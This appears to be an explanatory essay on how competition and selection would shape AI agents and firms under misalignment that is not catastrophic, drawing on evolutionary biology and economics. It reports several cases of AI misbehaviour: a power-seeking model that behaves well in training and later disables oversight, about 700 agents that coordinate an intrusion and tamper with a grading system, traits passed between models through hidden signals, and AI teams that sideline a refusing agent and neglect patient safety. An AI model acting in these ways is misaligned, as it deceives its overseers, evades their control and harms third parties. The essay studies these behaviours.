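# How market competition would shape AI systems and the firms that use them if misalignment causes no catastrophe

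## Selection, fitness and a world without catastrophe

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users want. Much of the writing on misalignment concerns catastrophe, in which AI systems take control from people or do harm on a mass scale. A milder outcome is also possible, in which companies use somewhat misaligned systems for decades and customers keep paying for the results. Those systems would still compete, as people kept some, copied some and dropped others, and the firms relying on them would grow or fail.

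Evolutionary biologists call it selection when a trait becomes more or less common because those who have it survive, grow or multiply at a different rate from those who lack it. It is an open question whether selection would change what AI systems and firms pursue if misalignment never caused a disaster.

Researchers asked this question well before any company sold AI agents. On 26 January 2015, the research group AI Impacts held a workshop on "multipolar" futures, in which many AI systems compete and none dominates. *List of multipolar research projects*, which came out of the workshop, asks what AI systems would value in such a future and gives "competitive dynamics" as one of five possible influences. Another item asks whether selective pressures would strongly favour goal-directed agents when many other designs were feasible. Neither project is among those the group marked as concrete,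 meaning likelier to come with specific questions and workable methods.

Ten years later, in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a handbook chapter for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) still treated the effect of competition on which agents companies train and deploy as an open question. They called it important and said economists have the tools to answer it. They addressed how evolution would shape AI preferences only in a footnote, which cites a single paper from 2007.

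### What selection needs

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential propagation), and offspring resemble their parents in this respect (heredity). While all three hold, the population evolves.

Lewontin's conditions are minimal. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so culture would serve as well as genes. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster. And the "individual" need not be an organism, since "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve". The unit of selection is whatever varies, multiplies and competes. Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*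 (2023) applies the same conditions to AI agents, and they can also be stated for models and firms.

| Unit | Variation | Heredity | Differential propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model (a trained network) | Models differ in training data, method and behaviour | A successor built from a model resembles it | Developers build on some models and retire others |
| Agent (a model with its instructions, memory and tools) | Agents running on one model can have different instructions and histories | A duplicate starts with the same model, instructions and memory | Owners run more copies of some agents and switch off others |
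| Firm | Firms differ in aims, routines and the AI they use | A firm keeps most of its routines from year to year, and others may imitate them | Some firms gain customers and capital while others shrink or close |

Some measurements bear on whether models meet these conditions. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and publish modified versions of each other's. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two models derived from the same parent were more alike than parent and child, which wouldn't happen if changes were small and random. Developers change models quickly and tend to change them in the same direction. The study compared licences, languages, task labels and documentation, so it shows heredity in how developers describe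 models, and only indirectly in what the models do. The pool has since grown to more than three million models, most of them descended from a few foundation models, according to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026).

There is more direct evidence that preferences pass from model to model. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers picked up the trait. The transfer failed when the two models had different starting weights, which suggested that it worked only between closely related models. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that share neither starting weights nor training text nor architecture. So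 models can inherit preferences that no developer meant to pass on.

The agent needs its own row because, as *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues, a model's preferences depend partly on where it is used. A company can stop using an agent but keep the model it runs on.

Firms fit Lewontin's scheme less neatly because an ordinary firm has no offspring. It can still double in size, and then twice as much of the economy runs on its routines. *Increasingly Radical Claims about Heredity and Fitness* (2022) disputes this part of Lewontin's account and argues that selection doesn't require heredity. The dispute matters less for firms because growth alone changes how common a trait is, and the change lasts if the firm stays recognisably the same while it grows. If AI made it possible to copy a whole firm, firms would be much closer to the biological case. Lewontin's own warning is more serious.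 He found plenty of theory about selection on units other than the individual but almost no direct evidence for it.

Units of selection also nest, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a mould in which a mutant particle multiplies faster than the normal one inside the cell, while any mould left with only the mutant dies. An agent could likewise be very good at persuading its firm to keep and copy it but bad for the firm. Selection within the firm would then spread the agent's traits, while selection between firms, the growth of some firms relative to others, would remove them.

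Fitness is the expected rate at which an AI system or firm grows or multiplies, relative to its rivals. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) equates fitness with the computing resources that people allocate to a program's descendants. For a firm, the natural counterpart is growth in sales or capital.

When all the copies face the same luck, the behaviour with the highest expected success for a single copy can wipe out the whole line. In an example from *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. Copies that took the rewarded action leave a fixed number of successors, and the rest leave none. A copy that always goes for the task succeeds 80% of the time, which is the best any single copy can do, but a population made up only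 of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. In the population with the highest long-run growth, 80% of copies go for the task and 20% follow the rule, even though the average copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

### How fast a trait spreads

The arithmetic of selection fits in one line:

new share = old share × own growth factor / average growth factor

A type's growth factor is its size at the end of a period divided by its size at the start, and the average growth factor weights each type by its share. Harris builds on this equation, and so do Lo and Zhao (2026) in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*.

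Suppose a type of firm makes up 1% of a market and grows 5% faster than its rivals each period. If the rivals stand still, the type's growth factor is 1.05 and theirs is 1. The average is 0.01 × 1.05 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.0005, so the type's share rises to only 1.0495% after one period. But the ratio of the type to its rivals starts at 1:99 and is multiplied by 1.05 each period, so it reaches 1:1 when 1.05 to the power t equals 99, which gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 periods. The type's share is about 10% after 50 periods, half after 94 and 99% after 188. These shares are the same if the rivals are growing too, because they depend only on the ratio of the growth factors.

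With a 5% advantage per period, reaching half the market takes 94 years if a period is a year and under eight years if it is a month. The monthly advantage is much larger, since 5% a month compounds to about 80% a year. An advantage that large is easier to imagine for software, which an owner can copy or delete in an afternoon, than for a company that has to hire and build.

A type that starts out rarer takes longer to spread, which Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty. The expected wait grows with the logarithm of one over the starting share. A type that starts at 0.1%, rather than 1%, needs about 142 periods to reach a half share. A type that starts at zero stays at zero, because selection only changes the shares of types that already exist.

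The example's weak point is its assumption that the 5% advantage stays constant over 94 yearly periods, which is hard to believe. Hadfield and Koh note that an agent's value may depend on which agents everyone else has bought. One type might work best alongside its own kind, while another might do well by exploiting a common rival. The second type's advantage would shrink as it spread and the rivals it exploits became rare. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions under which families of trained models evolve as Lewontin's scheme predicts. It lists this dependence on other agents, along with rapid changes in the environment, among the serious ways the theory can fail. The theory's assumptions fit small laboratory populations better than commercial markets.

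### Selection, redesign and learning

A market's AI systems can change a lot without selection. Suppose a firm runs ten customer-service agents and three of them mislead customers. If the firm deletes those three and copies the others, that is selection, because the mix of agents changes but no individual agent does. If its engineers rewrite the three, that is deliberate redesign. If the three learn on the job to stop misleading customers, that is individual learning. The average honesty of the ten rises in all three cases.

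The Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology that Harris reviews before turning to AI, separates selection from redesign. It splits the change in a trait's average into two terms. The first is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which captures selection. The second is the average difference between parents and their offspring, which includes the effect of redesign. *Task Ecologies* makes a similar distinction within AI development. It treats the adjustments within a single training run as being like an organism growing up, with selection beginning only when people choose among finished models.

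Redesign and learning are often much faster than selection. In Lo and Zhao's model, in each generation inherited learning closes a fixed fraction of the gap to the best behaviour. At 5% a generation, the gap halves in about 14 generations, however rare the best behaviour was initially. Learning also weakens selection, because as types become more alike, there are fewer differences for selection to act on.

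Selection is slow, but it is worth studying because redesign depends on what the designers measure. Lo and Zhao show that when the measure is wrong, a more extensive search only reaches the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection acts on realised growth regardless of what anyone measures, and in their model it can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. In a market, however, realised growth depends on what customers and investors reward, which may not be what the designers wanted either. Redesign can also undo the effects of selection. Harris points out that an AI system may design a successor that has little in common with it, and without further assumptions nothing in the model guarantees that fitness rises from one generation to the next.

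### Behaviour and preferences

Markets reward AI systems for what they do, so a system's preferences, meaning what it is stably disposed to choose, matter only through its actions. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes the problem this creates in training, which also selects on behaviour. One system might want high scores for their own sake. Another might want long-term power and see good scores as a way to be deployed. A third might have no overall goal, only habits that happen to score well. All three behave alike in training, so training can't distinguish them. Once deployed, they behave differently, and the power-seeking system may try to disable human oversight.

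Selection on behaviour therefore changes preferences when different preferences produce different behaviour in the environment where selection happens. Among Brennan and colleagues' agents, one that cares only about finishing tasks does as well as any agent can in a test environment that rewards nothing else. Its disregard for good conduct is a disadvantage only in environments that sometimes reward such conduct.

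An AI preference could also spread indirectly, by occurring in the same models as a skill that buyers pay for. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) separates selection *for* a trait from selection *of* it. Animals with hearts spread because hearts pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, which is a correlated trait because it became common without helping animals survive. Sober's test for distinguishing the two is to change one trait while holding the other fixed, which is easier with software than with animals.

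Either route requires preferences that differ between systems, and today's models may not differ much. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. Most of the models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, and all 20 avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Their rankings of question types agreed closely, with a median correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models. For types of professional work, the correlation was lower, around 0.5 to 0.6. Buyers can't select against a dislike of unwelcome truths if every model on sale has it. Preferences grew stronger and more consistent with capability, so selection may have more effect on later models, provided their preferences also diverge.

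Even then, selection alone is unlikely to explain an AI system's motivations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that the system's own reflection might be their main source.

### What the assumption leaves open

Assuming no catastrophe rules out takeover and mass harm. People still own firms, buy things and make laws, and no single AI system ends the competition by winning it. AI systems may still be misaligned, and people may still be bad at noticing it. Brennan and colleagues describe an episode from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators found that much of the activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system, though some agents refused or held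 back. The episode is an example of misalignment without catastrophe, and the differences in the agents' behavior provide the variation that selection needs.

Slow harm also remains possible. AI Impacts' list of risks peculiar to a multipolar world includes evolutionary dynamics that lead to an outcome nobody initially wanted. Hadfield and Koh summarise a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes that shows how this could happen through ordinary trade. Machines in the model can make either consumer goods or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to make more than one copy of themselves for each one used up, and buyers can't perfectly tell them from machines that work as intended. Prices then no longer direct resources to where people want them. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants spread until all economic activity consists of machines making machines and human consumption falls to zero.

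That end state would be a catastrophe by any definition, so the assumption excludes it. But the assumption allows most of the path there, in which the share of output that goes to people falls gradually without a takeover or mass harm.

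## How traits pass from firm to firm

A growing firm changes what the economy does only if it keeps behaving the same way as it grows. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, attributed this continuity to routines, the regular and largely automatic ways a firm makes products, hires people, sets prices and deals with breakdowns. In their theory, routines play the role that genes play in biology.

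A firm's routines are like a person's skills, in that much of the knowledge behind them is hard to put into words. Swimmers stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs, yet few of them know that they do this. A firm's knowledge is also spread among its employees. One knows the first names and hobbies of the important customers, another knows what to do when a certain machine vibrates too much, and nobody understands the whole. Routines also depend on a truce in the conflicts among the staff, which newcomers can upset.

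Routines change even when nobody wants them to. When an employee with unique knowledge leaves, the successor has to work out the job from clues and the advice of colleagues, some of whom will try to redefine it in their own favour. Nelson and Winter call the resulting change a mutation. They expected most undirected mutations to do harm, as in biology, because the parts of a complex organisation depend closely on each other.

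Copying a routine into a new plant is harder than maintaining it in the old one. The firm can use the old plant as a template by transferring a few experienced people, letting recruits watch experienced workers, and checking the original when something fails. But this disrupts the old plant, and some employees teach badly or would rather not reveal how easy their jobs are. Nelson and Winter cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a new machine for blowing lamp bulbs in Hungary fail for a year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

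A rival that wants to imitate the routine has no template. If the product is a new combination of standard parts, taking one apart may reveal enough to copy it. Otherwise the rival has to guess, or hire away the employees whom the original firm would have sent to its own new plant, and even the best copy differs substantially from the original.

Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, modelled this barrier using the number of elements in a strategy and the interactions among them. In *Reproducing Knowledge* (2001), he found that the firm that owns a strategy and its rivals copy simple strategies equally easily and very intricate ones equally badly. The owner has an advantage at moderate complexity. As a toy example, suppose a strategy works only if every element is right, and the owner gets each element right 99% of the time and a rival 90%. With one element, the two are nearly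 level. With 20 elements, the owner succeeds 82% of the time and the rival 12%. With 500, the owner succeeds less than 1% of the time and the rival practically never.

### When routines are software

The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that exceptional corporations can't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, whom nobody can copy. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines firms whose AI workers can be copied. A company could duplicate its best engineer, with skills, judgement and unspoken knowledge intact, or copy a team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI version of its chief executive. Patel is only "25% sure" that automated firms would work roughly like this.

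Exact copying would remove most of the obstacles that Nelson and Winter described. Duplicating an agent's file duplicates its knowledge, so nobody has to put that knowledge into words or teach it, and a saved agent doesn't resign. In the toy calculation, the owner's accuracy rises to 100% per element, so even a strategy with 500 elements copies perfectly, while a rival without the files is no better off than before. Software could therefore widen the gap between how well a firm can copy itself and how well rivals can copy it. A successful firm's traits would then spread mainly through its own expansion, except for traits that come from a model on sale to everyone.

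Patel also argues that copying would end the problem of employees who pursue something other than the company's profits. That holds only if the original manager pursued those profits, because a misaligned manager's priorities would pass to all 30,000 copies as exactly as its skills. But Patel expects the conflict of interest between AI managers and shareholders to get worse, since the managers would know everything about the firm and shareholders would know as little as they do today.

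### Superorganisms

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes an extreme version of the copyable workforce. The workers are emulations, software models that mimic human brains closely enough to do people's jobs. A superorganism is a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general in a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

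The superorganism's advantages come from deleting members freely. A worker's productivity varies through the day, so the group could save an emulation at its peak, run a copy for one short task, delete it and start the next task with a fresh copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. The group could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, build the next generation from the best and delete the rest.

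A superorganism can trust its members because copies from one saved state begin with the same motives, so it can test some of them exhaustively in staged situations and know what the others are like. It replaces each working copy after a limited time so that experience doesn't change the copy's values. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist this testing and replacement. If competition pushed wages down to the price of computing power, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid such emulations for hardware. Competition would then favour individuals with no instinct for self-preservation, although their lineage would persist.

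The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain. Species and human organisations enforce them within a brain or a team, but much less at larger scales. A workforce that keeps returning to one saved state would also innovate less. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind, and the version with the best average performance may be worse at each job than a copy specialised for it. Hanson thought that contracts and property rights could deliver most of the gains without shared values. For example, an emulation could agree, before it was created, that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. But he accepted that all the workers in some range of tasks would probably be copies of one intensively trained emulation.

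Whether a firm with specialised AI copies can keep one set of values depends largely on whether those copies can be merged again. Patel supposes they can, with a central AI reabsorbing whatever its copies learn. If Hanson is right, the specialists' values drift apart, and the firm again contains differences for selection to act on.

### What still resists copying

Some parts of a firm would be hard to duplicate even if all its workers were software. Every copy needs computing power, which someone has to build or rent. Patel expects intellectual property and industry data to become a firm's main protection against rivals. General Motors could hire or clone engineers as good as Tesla's and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving data it was trained on.

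The owner can copy the firm's data but not its legal position. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, point out that firms, not the teams inside them, make contracts with customers and suppliers. A duplicate set up as a separate company would therefore begin with the original's routines but none of its contracts. Where people still work alongside the AI systems, it would also have to hire its own staff and reach its own understanding with them about the work.

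Memory makes copies diverge too. Two identical agents that deal with different customers for a year will have different records to draw on and may no longer act alike. The firm can reset them, as Shulman proposed, but then it loses what they learned.

### Selection at two levels

How faithfully a firm copies its agents affects which traits spread, and the Price equation can show by how much. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies a two-level version of it to organisations that use AI. In a form that allows for any kind of change inside firms, it reads:

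change in average trait = [covariance of growth and trait across firms + average of (growth × change within the firm)] / average growth

Growth here means the growth factor, which is 1.2 for a firm that expands by 20%. The first term measures selection between firms. The second measures change within firms, weighted by each firm's growth.

Suppose two firms have 100 agents each. In firm A, 80% of the agents admit their mistakes, and the firm grows by 20%. In firm B, 20% do, and the firm doesn't grow. When choosing which agents to copy and which to drop, managers in both firms favor agents that seem never to make mistakes. This lowers the share that admits mistakes by five percentage points in each firm.

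| | Agents before | Of whom admit mistakes | Agents after | Of whom admit mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 80 (80%) | 120 | 90 (75%) |
| Firm B | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 | 15 (15%) |
| Both | 200 | 100 (50%) | 220 | 105 (47.7%) |

The average growth factor is 1.1 and the average share is 50%. Firm A's growth factor is 0.1 above average and its share is 30 points above average, and firm B is below both averages by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 0.1 × 30 = 3 points, and dividing by 1.1 gives a between-firm term of +2.7. The within-firm term is the average of 1.2 × −5 and 1 × −5, which is −5.5, divided by 1.1, or −5. The net change is −2.3 points, as in the table, so honesty becomes rarer even though the more honest firm grows faster.

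The two effects would cancel out if firm A grew by 40%. If it grew by more than that, the trait would become more common in the market even though it became rarer inside every firm.

If each firm copies one fixed configuration, its mix of agents stays the same as it grows. The within-firm term is then zero, and the average share of honest agents rises to 52.7% in the first period. If the growth rates held, the average would pass 70% within ten periods and approach firm A's 80%. The effect is larger if every agent in a firm is a copy of a single original. If firm A has only honest agents and firm B has none, the average again starts at 50%, but the same growth rates raise it to 54.5% in the first period. Making all of a firm's agents identical leaves no variation for selection within the firm to act on and increases the differences between firms.

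The equation measures a change without identifying its cause. It would still give +2.7 if firm A had grown because of a better location and honesty were only correlated with that growth.

### Traits that no agent has

In that example, a firm's honesty is the sum of its agents' honesty. Other traits depend on how the agents work together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides from hospital records whether to treat a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or discharge the patient. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to meet both. The team's project manager divided the work into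 eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders.

With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, about five for Opus 4.1, and about one for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested one explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the five models, but shrank to about four once the statistical analysis accounted for these three behaviours.

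Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best results came from making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. Every agent still ran on the same model, so the improvement came from how the team was organised.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker on a second task, a news recommender. The gap there was between three and 17 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of it for only one model. The evidence is also limited to five models, all from Anthropic.

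The study builds on earlier experiments that included some OpenAI models. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks, ten of them consulting jobs based on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. On average, teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics, although the researchers don't claim that every model shows the gap. One cause looks a lot like selection. When an agent refused to work on a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing it and continued without it, so its objection rarely reached the final document. Refusals explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap for Claude Opus 4.1, the model in the main results.

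The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the results don't show how often teams behave worse in ordinary work. But they count against the hope that copies with the same values will coordinate well. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams consisted of copies of one model, much like Patel's managers or a small superorganism, and still no copy took responsibility for what the team did.

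A firm passes on a trait like this only by copying its structure. If it duplicated all nine agents but left out the instruction that puts one coder in charge of safety, the copies would probably behave like the unsafe teams. Selection between firms can also change such traits without favouring one kind of agent over another. If customers paid for the business results in Shen and colleagues' tasks, the team structure would spread, and so would the less ethical behaviour that comes with it.

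### Rules as the thing that spreads

Harré's model treats a firm's internal rules as the trait that competition selects. The basic example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each get one year in jail if both cooperate and two years if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat goes free and the other gets three years. Cheating therefore always saves an agent one year. Harré then adds a firm rule that lengthens a cheat's sentence in proportion to the cheat's past offences. Once the extra penalty exceeds a year, each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does, even though the agents' preferences haven't changed.

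Firms with different rules then compete, and rule sets with above-average fitness spread. A rule set's fitness is a weighted sum of how well the people do, how well the AI agents do and how well the two complement each other, minus the cost of monitoring and enforcement. A rule that secures perfect cooperation can therefore lose to one that secures less but is cheaper to monitor and enforce.

Which rules spread depends heavily on the weights, which the model does not specify. If the market puts little weight on how well the people do, rules that make the AI agents productive but leave the staff doing worse will spread.

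Harré also splits the within-firm part of the Price equation into selection among people, selection among AI agents and terms for how each group's performance affects the other's fitness. The split is useful because a firm can replace its agents far faster than its staff. But Harré's version counts only selection inside the firm. If engineers rewrite the agents, that change needs a separate term, which could easily be the largest for AI systems.

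### Do firms reproduce?

Hodgson and Knudsen argue that firms can undergo selection even though they rarely have offspring, which a biologist might say evolution in the full sense requires. They use a definition from George Price, who devised the Price equation. Under his definition, a process is selection if it keeps some members of a set and discards others, as a shopper does when choosing apples from a stall, so bankruptcies are enough. Hodgson and Knudsen add that routines multiply even if firms don't, because profitable firms expand by copying their own routines and other firms copy those routines too.

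The reply succeeds, but discarding the worst firms only improves the average and creates nothing new. Complex adaptations build up when survivors are copied with small changes and selected again, many times over. Human firms do this slowly and inexactly, so selection mostly changes how common their existing traits are. Buying another company doesn't help much, because its routines seldom survive the takeover intact.

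In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes how AI could change that. Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, asks when a composite of different parts, such as people together with AI systems, becomes a unit of selection. The composite itself has to meet Lewontin's three conditions. If an AI system only lasts for decades and influences everyone around it, the composite doesn't meet them, because it leaves no descendants. But if a business held its routines, training methods and decision structures in portable AI systems, it could copy those systems to a new place, where they would recruit new people and form a descendant organisation that resembled its parent.

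Rainey expects such organisations to select, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines. In earlier transitions of this kind, the parts lost their independence, and the founding partner didn't always end up in charge. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies its energy, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Rainey calls the analysis of people and AI speculative.

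Portable routines also make it harder to treat the firm as the unit of selection. Hodgson and Knudsen set out conditions for selection to act on a firm as a whole. The firm's routines must be almost certain to end if the firm does, and the firm must be able to survive the end of any other single firm. Ordinary companies meet both conditions, since their routines exist in working relationships that bankruptcy breaks up.

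A firm run on software could fail both tests. If it rents its AI from one developer and can't work without it, the firm would collapse if the developer did. And if the firm's routines are stored as files, they can outlive the firm. Rainey describes cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils that outlived the animal they arose in and now spread from animal to animal as their own lineages. A configuration of agents could spread between firms in a similar way if one firm went bankrupt and its creditors sold the configuration to several buyers. The configuration would then be the unit of selection, because its success would no longer depend on the firm that first used it.

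## Whether competition between firms favours profit-seeking

If a firm's aims persist as it grows, competition between firms can make some aims more common. Since the 1950s, many economists have assumed that competition favours profit-seeking. If they are right, misaligned AI managers would be a minor problem for the economy as a whole, because they would either behave like profit-seekers or lose their firms to rivals that do.

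### Survival without foresight

The argument began with a doubt about whether firms can maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that an action taken under uncertainty has a range of possible results, and the ranges for different actions overlap. One investment may offer a higher average return and another a smaller spread, so telling a manager to pick the "maximum" doesn't tell them which to choose. But firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led to those results.

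Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might think they had planned their route. Similarly, an economist can predict that the average firm will use less labour after wages rise, even if every business insists that it never adjusts its workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour have lower costs, so more of them survive.

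A firm's long survival is weak evidence of skill, because luck alone can produce it. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

To survive in Alchian's account, a firm only has to make a profit and do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Friedman (1953) went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, arguing that a firm prospers and gains the resources to expand if its behaviour matches what an informed profit-maximiser would do, even if it acts from habit or by chance. Otherwise it shrinks, unless outsiders keep it alive. Friedman concluded that economists can treat firms as if they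 maximised profit.

Real companies don't obviously maximise profit. Most set prices by adding a markup to their costs, whereas a textbook profit-maximiser would work out how demand responds to price. The forum post *evolution and freedom* compares this with a problem in AI training, where selecting for one goal often produces agents that pursue things correlated with it.

### Winter's objections

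Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his dissertation, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), using simple models of an evolving industry. He later recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that the claim depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

Heredity is one of them. Selection rewards a firm for what it did last year, but it spreads the rule the firm goes on following. Suppose one bakery always charges $4 a loaf and another works out the best price every month. In a year when $4 is the best price, the first bakery does at least as well as the second, and better if the monthly analysis costs anything. If the price of flour then doubles, the first bakery's growth will have made a bad rule more common. Imitation, which Alchian treated as the economic counterpart of heredity, has a similar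 problem, because rivals don't know what to copy when a firm's profit came from luck.

Friedman's argument also depends on profitable firms expanding. If an owner withdraws and spends the profits, the firm doesn't displace its competitors, however well it is run.

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models what happens when owners do reinvest. Each capitalist in the model owns one firm and can finance it only from that firm's earnings. A profit-maximiser then drives out any rival whose return is consistently lower, provided their owners are equally patient and the rival's returns don't improve with size. This supports Friedman. But as firms grow, their output changes prices, and new prices change which firms are most profitable. In some of the paper's examples, the market cycles indefinitely instead of settling into the efficient state that economists wanted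 the argument to justify.

Outside investors don't necessarily help competition select firms that maximise profit. If all investors have correct expectations, they fund only those firms from the start, so there are no others for competition to remove. Blume and Easley show that investors with mistaken expectations don't necessarily go broke. Their wealth can even grow, and they can keep financing firms that don't maximise profit.

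### Beating a rival and earning the most

In the cases so far, a firm's behaviour has affected its own growth but had little effect on any particular competitor. When a market has only a few firms, each can also gain ground by hurting the others. Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) that selection can then favour "spiteful" firms, which lower their own profits but lower their rivals' profits more.

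In an example market, two firms with no production costs each decide how much to make, and the price equals 12 minus their total output.

| Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

Two profit-maximising firms each produce 4 units, because that is the most profitable response to a rival producing 4. If firm 1 raises its output to 6, its profit falls from 16 to 12, and firm 2's falls from 16 to 8. Firm 1 now earns less than before but more than firm 2, so if the firms grow in proportion to their profits, firm 1's strategy spreads.

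The process stops when both firms make 6 and earn nothing, because neither can then get ahead of the other by changing its output. If one firm cuts its output to q while the other stays at 6, the price rises to 6 − q. The first firm then earns q(6 − q) and the second earns 6(6 − q), so the first is behind by (6 − q)². At an output of 3, for example, it earns 9 and its rival earns 18. A profit-maximiser would make this cut, since 9 is better than zero, but it leaves the firm with half its rival's profit. Producing more than 6 doesn't help either, because the price is already zero.

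Firms that want to earn the most and firms that want to beat the others behave more alike as the number of firms grows. With 11 firms in the same market, profit-maximisers make 1 unit each and the price is 1. Profits fall to zero when each firm makes 12/11 units, or about 1.09, so the two kinds of firm would be hard to tell apart.

The result also depends on where a firm's competitors are. In one town with a market like this one, two profit-maximisers earn 16 each. In a second such town, an aggressive firm producing 6 units earns 12 and its rival earns 8. The aggressive firm earns more than its rival but less than the average of 13 across all four firms. If growth follows profit and firms from both towns draw on the same pool of capital, the aggressive type becomes rarer overall. Spite therefore helps a firm most when it is confined to one concentrated market.

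### Managers with other goals

In the table, making 6 lowers firm 1's profit as long as firm 2 keeps making 4. But if firm 2 knows that firm 1 will make 6 regardless, it does best by making only 3, and firm 1 then earns 18. A firm whose goal isn't profit can therefore earn more profit than one that pursues it directly.

John Vickers's *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) used this logic to explain why owners might hire managers with goals other than profit, such as size or sales. In the example, the owner of firm 1 could pay a manager based on profit plus a bonus of 3 per unit made. The manager's best output is then (15 − firm 2's output)/2, while firm 2 still makes (12 − firm 1's output)/2, so firm 1 makes 6 units and firm 2 makes 3.

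Firm 2's owner can do the same. If both owners choose their bonuses to earn as much as possible, each sets a bonus of 2.4 a unit. Each firm then produces 4.8 units, the price falls to 2.4 and each owner earns 11.52. Both owners would earn more if neither had hired such a manager, but an owner who dropped the bonus alone would earn even less.

An AI manager that valued output for its own sake could serve as such a commitment. It would be misaligned because it doesn't want what its owner ultimately wants, and the owner would profit from keeping it that way. But the rival must be able to see the manager's goal and believe that the owner won't quietly change it. If the rival doesn't know about the manager, it keeps making 4 and the first firm earns 12, less than it would earn without the manager.

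The direction of the effect depends on how firms compete. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms set prices rather than quantities, owners prefer managers who care less about sales than a profit-maximiser would, because a manager who is visibly reluctant to cut prices encourages rivals to keep theirs high. So strategic delegation gives firms a reason to move away from pure profit-seeking, but it doesn't favour any particular goal in its place.

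### Why profit-maximisers can go bankrupt

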